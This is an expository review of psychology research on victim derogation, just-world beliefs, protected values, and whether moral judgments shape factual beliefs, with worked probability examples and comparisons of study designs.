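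Even the clearest comparison does not directly measure whether people believed the woman deserved the shocks. Participants rated the impression she gave other people. They also answered a second set of questions, including how likely she was to get what she wanted out of life. They could reasonably give a more hopeful answer about someone who was about to be paid.

### Why do written stories have weaker effects?

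Later experiments have often failed to find victim derogation. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments from 1966 to 2016, with 5,947 participants. Each experiment varied how unjust an innocent victim's outcome was, for instance by making the injury worse or letting the attacker go unpunished. On average, people's opinion of the victim was 0.15 standard deviations lower when the injustice was greater (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), which is a very small effect. Results of individual experiments ranged from 1.69 standard deviations in the predicted direction to 0.81 in the opposite direction.

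Lerner thought that recent experiments had failed because most used short written stories. A calm reader has time to remember that decent people sympathize with victims, while someone watching a person in pain is more upset and more likely to rely on a crude association between bad outcomes and bad people.

To test this, Dawtry and colleagues asked 60 people to rank nine ways of learning about suffering by how upsetting they are, with higher numbers meaning more upsetting. A second-hand written description averaged 3.73, and watching over a live camera averaged 7.28. Each extra point was associated with an effect 0.13 standard deviations larger. Their regression predicts an effect of about 0.04 for the written description and 0.50 for the live camera.

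However, the more upsetting experiments were also older, and social norms may have changed since. In Dawtry and colleagues' list of experiments, the eight that used what looked like a camera feed all date from before 1980 and all showed someone in physical pain. Their effects ranged from 0.53 to 1.69. In three other experiments people witnessed an injustice in person, which the 60 raters had found more upsetting still, but the effects were only 0.12, 0.50 and −0.25. Those injustices were much milder, so the large effects may depend on seeing severe pain, or on some peculiarity of the shock experiments, rather than on vividness in general.

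There are also signs of publication bias. Published experiments found effects 0.26 standard deviations larger than unpublished ones, and small experiments found larger effects than big ones. Dawtry and colleagues recalculated the average effect under several assumptions about which results were missing.

| Assumed publication bias | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Moderate, favouring derogation | 0.04 |
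| Severe, favouring derogation | −0.21 |
| Moderate, favouring clear results either way | 0.13 |
| Severe, favouring clear results either way | 0.11 |

They doubt that the bias was severe and one-sided, because 40 percent of their experiments were unpublished and 47 percent had no statistically significant effect. But correcting for even a moderate bias of this kind would leave almost none of the average effect. The link with emotional impact remained under every assumption.

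### Watching a robbery

Dawtry and colleagues then tested emotional impact directly. In one experiment, 561 people either watched security footage of a real robbery or assault or read an accurate description of it. When participants compared the victim with themselves, those who had watched the footage rated the victim 0.29 standard deviations lower than those who had read the description. When they rated the victim without a comparison, there was no clear difference between the groups (0.04). The researchers suggest that a comparison lets people express a low opinion without feeling callous. Even those who watched the footage rated the victim only somewhat worse than themselves, averaging 6.78 on an 11-point scale where 6 means "the same as me" and higher numbers are worse. Those who read the description averaged 6.19.

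Upsetting footage could lower people's opinion of everyone in it by putting them in a bad mood, and the affect heuristic would predict something similar. To test this, Dawtry and colleagues showed or described one of the attacks to 801 people and told half of them that the victim was a drug dealer whose attackers wanted his drugs. If a bad mood were the explanation, the footage should have worsened ratings of the victim in both versions. It worsened ratings of the innocent man by about 0.8 points on the 11-point scale but made no clear difference to ratings of the drug dealer.

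Another possible explanation is that some viewers dislike how the man in the footage dresses, moves or reacts. These details would matter less to someone who had just learned that he sells drugs.

Twelve newer studies, reported in *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2026), also suggest that injustice matters in its own right. People were asked to show how similar they were to a victim by placing the word "You" near or far from the victim's name. They placed it further away when the victim's fate was unjust. This effect depended on the victim's innocence, so a general wish to avoid unpleasant things would not explain it, and it was independent of derogation and blame.

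Some experiments have found the opposite of derogation. In *Reactions to victims of crime* (1977), students listened to a woman describe a rape or a mugging, and generally held her less responsible when the crime was more severe. The 17 experiments in *Virtuous victims* (2021), with 9,676 participants, found that people often think victims of wrongdoing are more moral than non-victims who behaved the same way. In the preprint, Jordan and Kouchaki (2020) report that this does not apply equally to victims of accidents.

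The proposed explanation is that a good opinion of victims motivates people to help them and to punish the offender. This fits the comments that Lerner and Simmons collected, in which women who condemned the experiment thought better of its victim. Observers may direct their sense of injustice at an obvious wrongdoer instead of the victim. But if people raise their opinion of a victim for this reason, they are also letting a moral concern shape their beliefs about the victim's character.

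### Believing in a just world and needing to

Much of the other research on just-world beliefs uses questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree that the world is fair. People who agree more also tend to blame victims more. This correlation would exist even if nobody needed to believe that the world is fair, although it is often taken as support for Lerner.

Suppose an observer thinks that 20 people in 100 are bad, and that misfortune strikes 30 percent of bad people and 10 percent of good ones. She should expect six bad people and eight good people to suffer. If she hears that a stranger has suffered, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the stranger is bad from 20 percent to 43 percent, because six of the 14 sufferers are bad. Someone who thinks misfortune is random should keep the estimate at 20 percent. The first observer's assumptions may be wrong, but her conclusion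 follows from them, and she may not like it.

Belief in karma can extend such reasoning to any victim, since a misdeed in a past life could explain even a small child's injury. White and Willard (2024), in *Victim blaming and belief in karma*, had 831 people in India, Singapore and the United States rate an innocent victim, then think about karma and rate another. Participants attributed more negative traits to the second victim. They always thought about karma before the second rating, so repetition could explain some of the change. If thinking about karma did cause it, people may have been applying a doctrine they already accepted, without any wish to think badly of the victim.

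Questionnaire results also fit poorly with the idea that the responses in the first table can replace one another. If they can, someone who expects justice to prevail in the end should have less need to blame a victim now. But in *Just World Belief and Responsibility Attribution in Observed Verbal Sexual Harassment* (2026), a survey of male students, those with a strong belief in ultimate justice blamed the victim more and held the harasser less responsible.

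Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative*, investigated when just-world beliefs matter most. An identifiable victim might be harder to ignore than an anonymous one, and a conspicuous offender gives people someone else to blame. Niemi and Young (2016) found that wording that shifts attention from victims to perpetrators reduces victim blame.

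In Twardawski and colleagues' first experiment, with 363 people, information about the victim strengthened the link between just-world beliefs and victim blaming when no offender was salient, and weakened it when one was. Neither effect appeared when they repeated the experiment with an improved design and 1,143 people, although just-world beliefs still predicted blame and the presence of a second person still affected it. The original effects were probably due to chance or to details of the first design.

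Testing Lerner's hypothesis requires evidence about the need to believe in a just world. The shock experiment provides stronger evidence about this need than the questionnaires do, because it randomly varied whether the injustice would continue while keeping the victim's recorded behaviour the same. The three experiments in *Do Injustice and Mortality Salience Impact Secondary Victimization* (2023) tried to measure the need and test whether it explains why people blame or derogate victims. Exposure to injustice had no substantive effect on blame or derogation, so there was no effect for the need to explain.

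## Do people deny that their moral commitments have costs?

Keeping a moral commitment can be expensive, and the money could often have served another good purpose. A town that refuses to let anyone cut down an old forest gives up timber income that might have paid for a clinic. People who care about both the forest and the clinic can avoid a painful choice by believing that the town can afford the clinic anyway. This belief is about a fact, so it may be another case of reverse influence.

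Psychologists have studied this mainly through protected values, which are values that people say they would not trade for any amount of another good, especially money. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values come from rules about actions, such as "do not destroy species", and not from a concern for outcomes alone. They therefore expected protected values to have five properties:

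- **Insensitivity to quantity.** Breaking the rule once is as bad as breaking it many times. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of thinking that one abortion is as bad as 100.
- **Concern with one's own part.** A person may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if someone else will buy them instead.
- **Moral obligation.** The rule applies to everyone, including people who reject it.
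- **Anger** at the thought of a trade.
- **Denial,** through wishful thinking, that a trade is needed.

Of the five properties, only denial must involve a factual belief. A person with the other four could admit that the town will lose its clinic if the forest is saved, and still choose to save the forest.

In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that all five properties were associated with refusal to trade. They compared different values held by the same person, so the association is not simply due to some people agreeing with every strong statement they read.

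### How common is denial?

In *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, Lim and Baron (1997) asked 230 students about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students said that they did not oppose it, that it should be allowed only if the benefits were great enough, or that it should not be allowed under any circumstances. The last answer, which counted as a protected value, made up 54.5 percent of responses. The table shows the percentage of students in each group who agreed with four further statements, averaged over the 20 actions.

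| Statement | Not opposed | Opposed unless benefits are great | Opposed in all circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 43 | 50 | 36 |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 34 | 51 | 84 |
| People are obliged to try to stop this, even if they disagree | 36 | 58 | 83 |
| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60 | 60 | 85 |

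The last statement, which was the measure of denial, shows a clear difference, but it is mostly about opponents' motives. A student could think waste exporters are selfish and still accept that a ban would be expensive. The belief about motives may also come before the moral commitment, since someone who thinks only greedy companies need to export toxic waste has a good reason to support an outright ban.

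Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked about denial more directly. They asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and negotiating cuts to ten programmes, including famine relief and cancer surgery for the poor. Participants first said whether each cut would be acceptable if it saved enough money. They then said which programme they would cut from each of several pairs, either both protected or both unprotected, if they had to choose. They could also say that "choices like this can always be avoided".

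The 32 people who considered enough pairs of both kinds said they could avoid the choice in 23 percent of conflicts between protected values and 12 percent of other conflicts. Baron and Leshner conclude that people tend to feel that protected values don't conflict in reality. The difference gives this some support, but in about three quarters of the conflicts between protected values, people didn't claim that they could avoid the choice.

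Part of the difference may also come from how Baron and Leshner defined a protected value in this experiment. One qualifying answer was that savings large enough to justify the cut "do not happen in the real world". People who gave it had already denied that the conflict would arise, and were then more likely to say that they could avoid it. They gave this answer for only 8 percent of the cuts, but the difference is also small, at 11 points.

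### A hospital budget

Suppose a hospital has $10 million for two programmes, cancer surgery for patients who cannot pay and intensive care for newborns. Each costs $6 million. One of the hospital's trustees believes three things:

1. The hospital must never cut the surgery.
2. The hospital must never cut newborn care.
3. The two programmes cost $12 million, and the hospital has $10 million.

If the third belief is true, the hospital cannot obey both rules. The trustee could relax one of them, or admit that the hospital will do something wrong whatever it decides. Or she could reject the third belief and say, "We can afford both, because we waste at least $2 million on administration." This denial is a factual claim that an accountant could check, and the importance of surgery or newborns is not evidence for it. The denial also resembles belief overkill, because it makes every consideration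 favour the same decision.

She may be right, since hospitals do waste money. We could test whether her values have influenced her estimate by changing the shortfall for a reason unrelated to waste. Suppose the state reduces the hospital's grant by $1 million. If she got her estimate from the accounts, she should still say that the hospital wastes about $2 million, and accept that it now has to cut something. If she now finds $3 million of waste, her estimate depends on how much money she needs.

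She may also not believe what she says. "We can afford both" is useful to say in a negotiation, whatever the accounts show. Lim and Baron asked their students whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Students said yes slightly more often for actions they opposed in all circumstances (50 percent) than for actions they opposed less absolutely (43 percent), but the difference was reversed for nine of the 20 actions. Lim and Baron therefore doubt that posturing alone explains protected values. However, they asked about exaggerating opposition, and people may be more willing to exaggerate what a budget can cover.

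Most of the participants who imagined being president in Baron and Leshner's study did not deny that their commitments had costs. When two protected values conflicted, they gave one priority in 53 percent of cases and preferred to cut some of both in 35 percent. The figures for unprotected values were similar, at 57 and 45 percent. In 66 percent of the conflicts between protected values, they did not call either cut morally wrong.

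### Refusing to use a fact

The trustee may dislike even thinking about how much a patient's surgery is worth. Psychologists call exchanging a sacred (roughly, "protected") value for money a taboo trade-off. In the first two of the five studies in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded to such trades with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", which means trying to reaffirm their own commitment to the value. These reactions give people a motive to deny that their commitment has a cost, because a trustee who believes there is $2 million of waste doesn't have to consider the trade.

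Two of the other studies were about "forbidden base rates". A base rate is how common something is in a group. For example, an insurer might know that fires are more frequent in certain neighbourhoods, and that most people who live there are Black. Tetlock and colleagues found that racial egalitarians were the least likely to use base rates linked to race, and the angriest at people who did. Egalitarians who had inadvertently used such figures later tried to show that they were fair-minded.

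Declining to use a fact is different from disbelieving it. A juror can ignore an illegally obtained confession without thinking it is false. Similarly, an egalitarian may accept the fire statistics and think it unfair to charge careful householders more because of where they live. Neither her refusal to use the statistics nor her anger shows that her moral view has changed a factual belief. The refusal may even make such a change less likely, because someone who feels free to say "that is true, but we must not use it" has no need to dispute the figures.

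But if her employer insisted that she use every accurate statistic, disputing the figures might be her only way to avoid charging more. An experimenter could test whether moral views affect what people believe, as well as which statistics they use, by paying people for accurate estimates of the number of fires in each neighbourhood.

### Do protected values give way?

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people call a value absolute because they have not thought hard about exceptions, just as someone might agree that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. If so, people may overlook the costs of their commitments without denying them. The trustee, for example, might never have added up the two programmes.

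To test this, Baron and Leshner asked 63 people about eight actions, such as causing the extinction of fish species. Some participants then had to imagine a benefit great enough to justify four of the actions. When they answered the questions again, the share of these four that they ruled out whatever the benefit had dropped from 48 to 34 percent. The share for the other four barely changed (46 and 47 percent). Apparently, people did not look for exceptions until someone asked them to.

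The instructions suggested that people could probably imagine such benefits if they tried, which may have encouraged some to make exceptions. The exceptions were also fairly modest. Of the 33 that people found for values they had protected, 20 traded a good for the same kind of good, such as lives for lives, and only nine named a different kind. Someone who would let two species die out to save twenty may still refuse to let one die out for money. In another experiment, asking for exceptions reduced the overall share of protected values only from 57 to 54 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

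People also sometimes set aside protected values when the harm was unlikely. In an experiment about approving genetically engineered wheat, 49 people considered possible harms such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of wild plants. In some cases they said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved the wheat in 43 percent of those cases, compared with 7.5 percent when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

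Participants may have treated a 1 in 10 million chance of harm as zero, which would be a small factual error and not a compromise. Baron and Leshner raise this possibility themselves, and in a further experiment they varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values accepted a small amount of harm more readily than a large amount. The amount mattered about as much to them as to others, and Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

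### The wording of the question

Whether people with protected values seem to ignore quantity depends on how researchers ask. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) linked these values to a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. In one scenario from this research, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but make two other species downstream extinct. The researchers asked for the largest number of extinctions at which people would still open the dam. People with protected values gave lower numbers, as though the act of destroying a species mattered more to them than how many species survived.

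Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave this question, and two like it, to half of 74 students. They asked the other half five separate questions about each story, such as whether they would open the dam if it destroyed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Students who held more protected values accepted less harm to prevent a greater one when given the original wording (a correlation of −0.57), but more when given the five separate questions (0.38).

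Bartels and Medin think that the first wording draws attention to whether to act at all, and the second to the balance of gains and losses. They compare this to owning an heirloom. Someone may refuse to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price because it is precious. They also report Baron's objection that a student who would open the dam in every case may simply prefer to act, whatever the numbers.

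If people with protected values weigh numbers when a question invites them to, they can probably see costs. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers about environmental choices whether the wording stressed good or bad outcomes, while the wording easily swayed people with few protected values. Those with protected values also tended to prefer action, contrary to what Ritov and Baron had found.

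Offering money is often a poor way to change a protected value, perhaps because it turns a difficult political compromise into a taboo trade-off. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes research by Ginges and Atran in which students at Indonesian religious schools became less willing to compromise on Islamic law when the deal included a material incentive. Dehghani found a similar pattern among Iranians asked about giving up their country's nuclear programme.

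*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade-off they would otherwise find outrageous if someone presents it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. The hospital's trustee might refuse to end cancer surgery to save $6 million, but agree to reduce it to keep the newborn unit open.

Tetlock describes the reframing as rhetorical, and it can be a trick, as when an administrator mentions newborns but intends to spend the money on a new lobby. But if the money would go to the newborn unit, he has told the trustee something true about what her commitment costs. She may have changed her mind because she had not known or considered this, which would be ordinary reasoning from a fact to a moral judgment.

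## Does the moral judgment come first, or the factual belief?

Surveys like Liu and Ditto's cannot show whether people's moral judgments or their factual beliefs came first. To find out, researchers have tried changing people's moral views without giving them any facts, reminding them of moral views they already hold, showing them scientific claims that offend them, and questioning the same people more than once.

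### Changing only the moral view

In their third study, Liu and Ditto asked people about the morality and the effects of capital punishment, had them read one of two essays, and then asked again. One essay argued that capital punishment is inherently moral, and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned benefits or harms, so readers learned nothing about murder rates or mistaken convictions.

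Each essay changed readers' moral views in the intended direction, and their factual beliefs changed too. Liu and colleagues report that people who read the essay against capital punishment came to think it more likely to kill innocent people and less likely to prevent crime. People who read the essay in favour came to expect greater benefits and fewer drawbacks. They describe the direction of these changes but not their size, so their account does not show how much of the correlation in their surveys this process could explain.

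The experimenters chose which essay each person read, and both groups answered the same questions twice, so neither readers' existing politics nor the repetition can easily explain why the groups' answers diverged.

But an essay could change a factual belief without first changing a moral one. An essay against executions may remind people of wrongful convictions they have read about, even if it doesn't mention any. Some readers may take a well-argued essay as a sign that thoughtful people oppose the death penalty, and assume that those people have looked at the evidence. Others may guess what the experimenters expect and answer accordingly. A third essay that described both moral positions without defending either would show how much people's answers change just from thinking about the subject.

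### Reminding people of their values

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, used a gentler method. In January 2020, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans and asked about migration, eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. They paired a moral statement on each issue with a factual one, for example "It is wrong to eat animals" with "Animals feel less pain than humans". They chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus.

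The main test compared 385 of these people who rated the moral statements before the factual ones with 375 who rated only the factual ones. Nobody read an argument or received any new information. If thinking about values changes factual beliefs, the two groups should give different answers about the facts.

Overall, their answers were almost the same, and the small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Barron and colleagues found a difference when they divided people by their politics. The table gives average beliefs, calculated from their regression, on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean beliefs that support moral positions typical of the left.

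| | Factual questions only | Moral questions first |
|---|---|---|
| People on the left | 3.59 | 3.67 |
| People on the right | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The moral questions widened the gap by 0.20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.33. This change is small on a five-point scale but large compared with the original gap. It does not show up in the overall figures because the two camps moved in opposite directions. Barron and colleagues preregistered the prediction, but not this exact regression. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also widened, by 0.29 points, as did the gap between Clinton and Trump voters, by 0.32.

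Barron and colleagues think this may be conformity. On that interpretation, a question about abortion reminds people of their political camp, and they then give the factual answer they associate with it. Moral coherence would also widen the gap, because people on the left and right tend to have different values. The two explanations imply different results for people who disagree with their own camp. When a conservative thinks abortion should be legal, a question about her values should move her factual beliefs to the left if she wants them to fit those values, but to the right if she wants to fit in with other conservatives. Barron and colleagues could not make this comparison directly, because the people who rated only factual statements never reported their values.

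The change may also have affected only what people said they believed. Participants received no reward for accurate answers, and Barron and colleagues cannot rule out that some gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. At the end, participants divided $3 between themselves and a charity for each of six issues, and one of the six decisions was carried out. Answering the moral questions first had no substantial effect on how much they gave.

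This was a weak treatment, though. Participants only thought about values they already held, and those values may have shaped their factual beliefs years earlier. The experiment could detect only whatever further change a few questions produced.

### Claims that offend people

In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) tested whether people judge evidence more harshly when it supports an offensive conclusion. They wrote short reports of imaginary scientific studies and asked 101 people online to rate them. Three of the reports supported offensive claims, such as that men are more successful than women partly because they have greater cognitive abilities. The other three supported neutral claims, such as that eating breakfast helps people maintain a healthy weight.

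People rated the offensive reports lower than the neutral ones on all five questions, by 0.22 to 0.38 standard deviations. For example, the offensive reports averaged 3.36 out of 5 for being well conducted, compared with 3.76 for the neutral reports. One of the five questions, whether the research should receive funding, is not a question of fact.

Colombo and colleagues wanted to show that offensiveness mattered beyond how believable the claims already were, so they asked 40 Dutch students to rate the claims beforehand for offensiveness and credibility. But the neutral claims were more credible on average, at 2.41 out of 5 compared with 1.65 for the offensive ones. The breakfast claim, at 3.85, accounts for nearly all of this difference. Without it, the neutral average falls to 1.69. Someone who already thinks breakfast is healthy may rate a study that agrees with her highly, whether or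 not the other reports offend her.

A second experiment, with 141 students in the Netherlands and Germany, had weaker results. Students again rated the offensive reports as less plausible, by 0.28 standard deviations. They also rated them as less convincing, by 0.19, but that difference could be due to chance, and the other three ratings showed no clear difference. Colombo and colleagues had promised half of the students extra money if their ratings matched those of an expert panel, which did not exist. The promise raised students' ratings of the reports overall but did not clearly change the effect of offensiveness. That effect was already so small that a reduction would have been hard to detect.

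They also suggest a better test, in which everyone would first rate the credibility of the same neutral claim. Half would then learn something that makes the claim morally troubling, and everyone would read the same report. Both groups would have the same evidence and the same initial credibility, which was not true of the reports about sexism and breakfast. The troubling information would have to be irrelevant to whether the claim is true, because otherwise it could reasonably change people's ratings.

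### Following voters through a campaign

If moral judgments shape factual beliefs, strong moral views should predict later changes in factual beliefs. *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign* (Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka, 2015) tested this with surveys of 1,513 supporters of Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. In September 2012, participants reported their moral conviction about each candidate, meaning how far their attitude to him reflected their sense of right and wrong. They also listed up to three consequences of each candidate winning and rated how harmful or beneficial these would be. Fewer than half answered the questions again in a second survey before the election.

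People who held stronger moral convictions in September about their preferred candidate later came to expect more benefits from his victory. Across the whole sample, the consequences people expected in September did not predict how their moral convictions would change. Both results suggest that the moral convictions came first.

Other results fit moral coherence less well. Stronger conviction about the preferred candidate also predicted a decrease in the harm people expected from his rival. Brandt and colleagues had not expected this, and moral coherence would suggest the opposite. Some results also suggested that beliefs about consequences can come first. Among liberals and conservatives, people who expected more benefits from their own candidate later became more morally convinced about the rival, though the effects were small (standardized coefficients of 0.12 and 0.21). Among moderates,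 the relation was negative (−0.20).

Brandt and colleagues advise caution about these differences because hardly anyone expected their own candidate to do harm. On average, people rated their candidate's expected effects at about 6 out of 7. This also weakens the main result, since it is hard to detect the influence of a belief that nearly everyone shares.

One belief can also precede another without causing it, because something else may cause both. For example, someone who starts watching a partisan news channel in August might feel morally certain by September and have learned her candidate's promised benefits by October. A feeling could also shape both the moral view and the belief about consequences, as in the affect heuristic. Enthusiasm for the preferred candidate and hostility to the rival both predicted later moral conviction, and conviction predicted later enthusiasm and hostility.

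Voters also wrote a new list of expected consequences in each survey. Someone who mentioned health insurance in September and jobs in October might give a higher rating the second time without having changed her mind about either.

### The same results without a motive

People with different prior beliefs can reasonably judge the same evidence differently. Kunda reported an early version of this objection to motivated reasoning, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a modern version against research on political reasoning. Experimenters often compare how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same information and attribute the difference to political motives. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the world, which could produce the difference without any motive.

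The objection applies to a famous experiment on motivated reasoning. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and found more flaws in the other. According to Colombo and colleagues' summary, people also became more certain of their original beliefs.

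Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80 percent chance that executions deter murder. She expects 70 percent of studies to be sound, meaning that they get the right answer, and the rest to be no better than a coin toss. If a study finds deterrence, then by the rules of probability she should raise the chance that it is sound from 70 to 79 percent. If it finds no deterrence, she should lower that chance to 48 percent. An opponent who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance of deterrence should make the opposite judgments. Each will find the study that agrees with their belief more convincing, even if both care only about the truth.

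After reading both studies, however, the supporter should still think the chance of deterrence is 80 percent and the opponent should still think it is 20 percent, because the studies cancel out. In this example, different starting beliefs explain why people rated the studies differently but not why they became more certain. More complicated assumptions might explain the added certainty too. For instance, the supporter has good reason to examine a surprising study closely, and she may find real flaws in it. But she should also remember that she examined the other study less closely.

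Different starting beliefs do not explain the effect of Liu and Ditto's essays so easily, because the experimenters decided who read which one. But a related explanation may work. A reader may treat the wrongness of an act as evidence about its effects. Suppose she thinks that wrong policies have an 80 percent chance of failing and permissible ones a 50 percent chance. She might have noticed that people who defend cruel policies tend to ignore evidence. Before reading an essay, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the death penalty is wrong, so her estimate that it will fail is

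0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The essay convinces her that the chance it is wrong is 60 percent. Her estimate that it will fail becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

She now expects the policy to fail slightly more often, although the essay gave her no facts about it and she doesn't want to believe that it fails. This is reverse influence without motivated reasoning. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether morally wrong policies really do fail more often.

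This explanation also limits the increase in her estimate to 0.06, which is the change in her moral view (0.2) multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates (0.3). If the essay had raised her estimate to 0.80, inference from wrongness would explain only a third of the change. Experimenters could therefore ask people beforehand how often wrong and permissible policies fail and then check whether the essays move their beliefs further than those answers imply.

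But this test would not show where the 80 percent came from. She may have believed for years that the policies she dislikes do not work, and then generalized from those policies to others. If so, a motive could have produced the starting belief that makes her present reasoning look impartial.

### Separating motives from starting beliefs

The economist Michael Thaler avoids this problem by choosing messages that should have no effect on an unbiased person's trust in their source. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), he asks people for an estimate they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message that the true figure is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge whether its source is truthful.

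For example, a woman estimates that a policy prevented 100 crimes and thinks the real number is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then receives a message that it is higher. A truthful source would send this message if the number were higher, and a false source would send it if the number were lower. She considers both equally likely, so the message should not change her trust in the source.

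Little and Nunnari (2025) nevertheless report, in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, that people trusted messages more when the messages supported what they wanted to be true. Barron and colleagues likewise report that people trusted news more when it agreed with their party. Different starting beliefs cannot explain this if people really think the true number is equally likely to be above or below their estimate. But if the woman secretly thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the number is above 100, she should also think there is a 60 percent chance that a source saying so is truthful.

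Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They relied on the fact that the order in which information arrives should not affect a rational person's final belief. Suppose a voter thinks the odds that a proposal is good are 1 to 1. Her party's endorsement triples the odds, and an argument against the proposal halves them. Her final odds are 3 to 2 whichever she hears first. But if the endorsement makes her want to like the proposal, hearing it first may lead her to dismiss the argument.

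In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, such as a 2024 plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either party's politicians in favour. Participants said they were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians endorsed it than when the other party's did. They also rated reasons that agreed with their earlier view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, much as Lord and colleagues' participants had preferred the study that supported their view. But the endorsement had no greater effect when it came first. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data rule out an increase of much more than one point.

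In the second experiment, another 1,500 people were randomly assigned to write arguments for or against three of the proposals. Some knew their side before reading information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Arguing for a proposal rather than against it raised people's support by 7.1 points when they learned their side after reading, and by 11.8 points when they knew it beforehand.

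Little and Nunnari also asked people to predict how many others would support each proposal, and paid them for accuracy. Knowing one's side early affected these predictions too, though only about half as much as it affected support. The predictions are the clearer evidence that factual beliefs changed, because support for a proposal is not a factual belief.

However, the people in this experiment may not have wanted their side to be right. The most persuasive writers could earn a bonus, so participants had a reason to look for useful points, and those points may have changed their minds. Barron and colleagues found no such effect when they told 363 people that someone else would see their answers before choosing a donation. But those people could send only their ratings, not an argument, so they had little reason to look for points.

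Neither experiment used a moral essay. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by giving people a moral essay either before or after a mixed set of findings about deterrence. A moral view that serves only as ordinary evidence should have the same effect in either order, so if the essay has a greater effect when it comes first, it is probably changing how people process the findings.

Even this would miss motives that shaped people's starting beliefs. Little and Nunnari accept that almost no design could detect such motives, because people who have them respond to new information exactly as they would if they had come to the same belief honestly. They think these motives matter less in the long run, since people who process evidence rationally should eventually converge. But on a question like deterrence, where decades of research have settled little, convergence could take a very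 long time.

### Moral reasons for believing something

All these tests treat accuracy as the standard for beliefs about facts. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), Cusimano and Lombrozo asked whether ordinary people share that standard. In three studies, they found that people often treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for belief. For example, someone may think that a man ought to believe his friend is innocent of a crime, even though an impartial look at the evidence suggests the friend is guilty.

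People demanded less evidence for a belief that would be morally good to hold than for one that would be morally risky. They also sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a reason in itself to hold it, and so recommended beliefs that the evidence did not support.

Asking for more evidence before accepting a belief that could do harm if false can be sensible. A reader who wrongly accepts that women have lower cognitive abilities may treat her colleagues unfairly, while a mistake about breakfast would do little harm. She could give both claims the same probability and still refuse to endorse the offensive one. Some of Colombo and colleagues' participants may have done this when they said a report was unconvincing.

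Treating moral value as a reason for belief in its own right is harder to defend as a way of finding the truth. It also differs from the bias that Kunda describes, which people do not notice in themselves. Someone who believes her friend because she thinks loyalty requires it already knows her reason and approves of it, so warning her about bias may not help.

But Cusimano and Lombrozo's results concern what people think others should believe, and people don't always follow their own standards. Many people who would give a friend the benefit of the doubt may also see no reason to give it to a government policy.

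### What each design can establish

The table compares the designs in terms of what a clear result from each would establish.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Essays about right and wrong | A moral argument can change factual beliefs | Whether a motive, a memory or an inference changes them |
| Moral questions before factual ones | Thinking about a moral issue can change stated beliefs | Whether people follow their own values or their political camp |
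| Offensive and neutral reports | People judge offensive claims more harshly | Whether they take offence or already doubt the claims |
| Surveys of the same people over time | One belief predicts later changes in another | Whether something else causes both |
| Messages that should not affect trust | People trust welcome messages too much | Whether moral views create the same bias |
| The same information in a different order | An early goal or cue changes how people use later information | Whether a motive shaped their starting beliefs |

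Liu and Ditto used moral arguments to change people's beliefs about consequences, and their experiment is the most direct evidence that a moral view can come first. But it cannot show how often this happens outside an experiment. For someone like Senator Coash, who says he turned against executions after learning how the death penalty works, the factual belief may well have come first.

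## What happens when the facts are corrected?

If a moral view depends on a factual belief, correcting the belief should change the view. For that to happen, people have to accept the correction and then revise their moral view to fit it.

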